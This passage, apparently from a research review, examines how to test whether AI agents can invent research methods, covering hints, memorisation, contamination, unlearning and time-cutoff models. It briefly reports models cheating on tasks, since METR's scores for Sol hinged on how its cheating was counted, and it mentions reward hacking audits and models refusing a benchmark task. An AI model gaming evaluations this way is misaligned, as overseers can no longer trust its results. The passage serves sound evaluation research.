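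More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least in research on a fixed problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18) and the cost rose by 53%. But the guides that Zhong and colleagues gave their agents roughly doubled Opus 4.6's average improvement, so Sol and Fable 5 may not have been at their best.

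Better support may also help a model succeed more often on problems it can already sometimes solve, without helping it solve new ones. When Zhao and colleagues had one model check its own failed attempts and explain what was wrong, its average recovery rate rose from 20.5% to 30.1%. With a stronger model as the checker, it rose to 36.6%. The model recovered ten of the 20 algorithms in each of the three cases.

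Hints did help the models recover more algorithms. With step-by-step instructions, two of the three models recovered every algorithm at least once. One of the two had failed all 128 times to find a fast method for identifying the majority item in a list, but succeeded every time with the instructions. However, instructions like these contain the idea the model is supposed to invent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting can bring it out and absent if the model needs more training. This definition is too generous for invention, because with a detailed enough prompt, a model would count as having a latent ability to invent almost anything. The tester has to decide how much help a model can get and still be credited with the idea.

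Prompts can affect an agent's honesty as well as its ideas. METR believes that a task's wording influences how often models cheat, and its results for Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate of reward hacking on TasteVal partly to careful prompts. Their audit flagged none of the latest models' final submissions. Perhaps different instructions would also have stopped the agents in InnovationEval from using their budget on reruns. But the agents would still have needed a better idea, and Fable 5 fell short even when it had the paper.

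A refusal can also look like inability. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, and their results barely changed when they left the task out entirely.

### A score that could miss a different idea

InnovationEval gave credit for any new technique that raised the chosen score. Other benefits would not have counted, such as saving memory, as Lion does, or helping a model keep its old skills, as Shenfeld and colleagues wanted. A sound idea could also score badly in its first version. SDPO itself did worse than GRPO until Hübotter and colleagues stabilized the teacher.

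The objection is reasonable in general but weak here. The agents knew what they had to improve, and Owen and Bye examined the methods as well as the scores and found no useful innovation. Anyone who thinks the agents had a valuable idea that the score didn't reflect would have to identify it.

This objection applies more strongly to tests that reward resemblance to human work. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, gives models the research literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. It covers four fields and more than 90,000 proposals, so it does not depend on one target. The models' proposals matched the published work fairly well on broad directions and much less well on concrete approaches. But a valuable proposal would get a low score if nobody pursued the idea in 2026.

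### The timing problem

A reinvention test needs an older model that has not seen the answer. By the time the results are ready, developers may have released stronger models that have seen it, as happened with InnovationEval. If the compute multiplier of the best models on TasteVal keeps doubling every three months, a result published six months after a model's release will be for a model with about a quarter of the best multiplier at that point.

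Testing the newer model makes a success hard to interpret. Suppose the chance that it remembers the method is one half, and that it succeeds 60% of the time if it remembers and 5% of the time if it has to invent. After a success, the probability that it remembered is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

Failures by such models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, are easier to interpret because these models are less likely to have failed for lack of the idea.

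Memory can help in ways that are difficult to detect. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test of scientific inquiry based on published papers, every model but DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers that appeared after its knowledge cutoff. Newer papers may be harder, but Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect without changing the problems. When they prevented four models from writing an algorithm's name while solving a problem, without changing what the models knew, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points.

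Disguising a known discovery is not a reliable way to control for recall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted an existing one. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes used real names and 48% of the time, about chance, when they used made-up ones. Yet it always picked the correct answer for Einstein and Lorentz, even when the names were disguised. Made-up names also sharply lowered its score on two episodes that the researchers had constructed themselves, which suggests that familiar names help with more than recall.

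### Comparing the remedies

Several designs avoid part of the timing problem, but each introduces another way for a test to mislead.

| Design | What else could explain a success | What else could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Published target, older model | Hints in earlier work | The model is out of date |
| Published target, newer model | Memory of the paper | Poor execution of a known idea |
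| Unpublished target | A leak, or lenient graders | The target is too hard, or the graders prefer their own approach |
| Unlearning | Leftover memory | Damage to other abilities |
| Model trained only on old text | Later text among the training data | Too little training data |

Unpublished targets are the most direct remedy, because a tester can use the strongest model available. Kirgis and colleagues did this in their shadow evaluations, where the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers served as graders. People who have not seen the work can also serve as a control group, which is hard to arrange for published targets. However, nobody yet knows whether an unpublished method will hold up, and the target stops being usable once the paper appears. A large company could collect its own unpublished methods, but outsiders would have to trust its choice of targets.

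Models trained only on text from before a certain date could be tested on later discoveries that are known to be valuable. For example, researchers could ask a model with no text from after 2016 to improve on that year's language models, and see whether it arrives at the transformer. So far, though, such models have been trained on relatively little text. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), two of the larger projects are Ranke-4B, with 80 billion tokens and cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, with 54 billion tokens from before 1913. Ordinary pretraining uses at least sixty times as much. If models trained on so little text failed to invent something, that would be little evidence about the models that companies now use as research agents.

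It is also hard to keep later text out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had information about the president in 1936, and another, supposedly limited to London texts from 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". The examples used in post-training need a date limit as well, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points out. This would matter for a target like SDPO, because developers often train on answers written by newer models, and those answers could contain the idea.

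Zhao and colleagues considered training a clean model prohibitively expensive, and unlearning takes far less computing. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) had proposed unlearning as a test of discovery, but noted that a little fine-tuning or prompting can often bring the forgotten material back. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as approximate upper limits on the models' ability to invent.

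The rates could also be too low, because unlearning can damage a model. After Gemma-4-12B unlearned a method for reversing a step used in file compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 45.6%, so its failure to recover that method is weak evidence. But Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed all 128 times, and its score on the same competition fell by only about two points, so damage can't be the whole explanation.

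A different approach is to set no target and record which methods from AI systems other researchers later adopt. This credits ideas that no tester foresaw, and contamination matters less because a method that already existed would usually have users already. DiscoPOP's inclusion in TRL is a small example. But adoption takes months or years, and it depends on who promotes a method and how easy it is to use. Companies may also keep their best methods secret. A lack of adopted AI methods would mean little without the adoption rate for human methods, which also go mostly unused when there are dozens to choose from.
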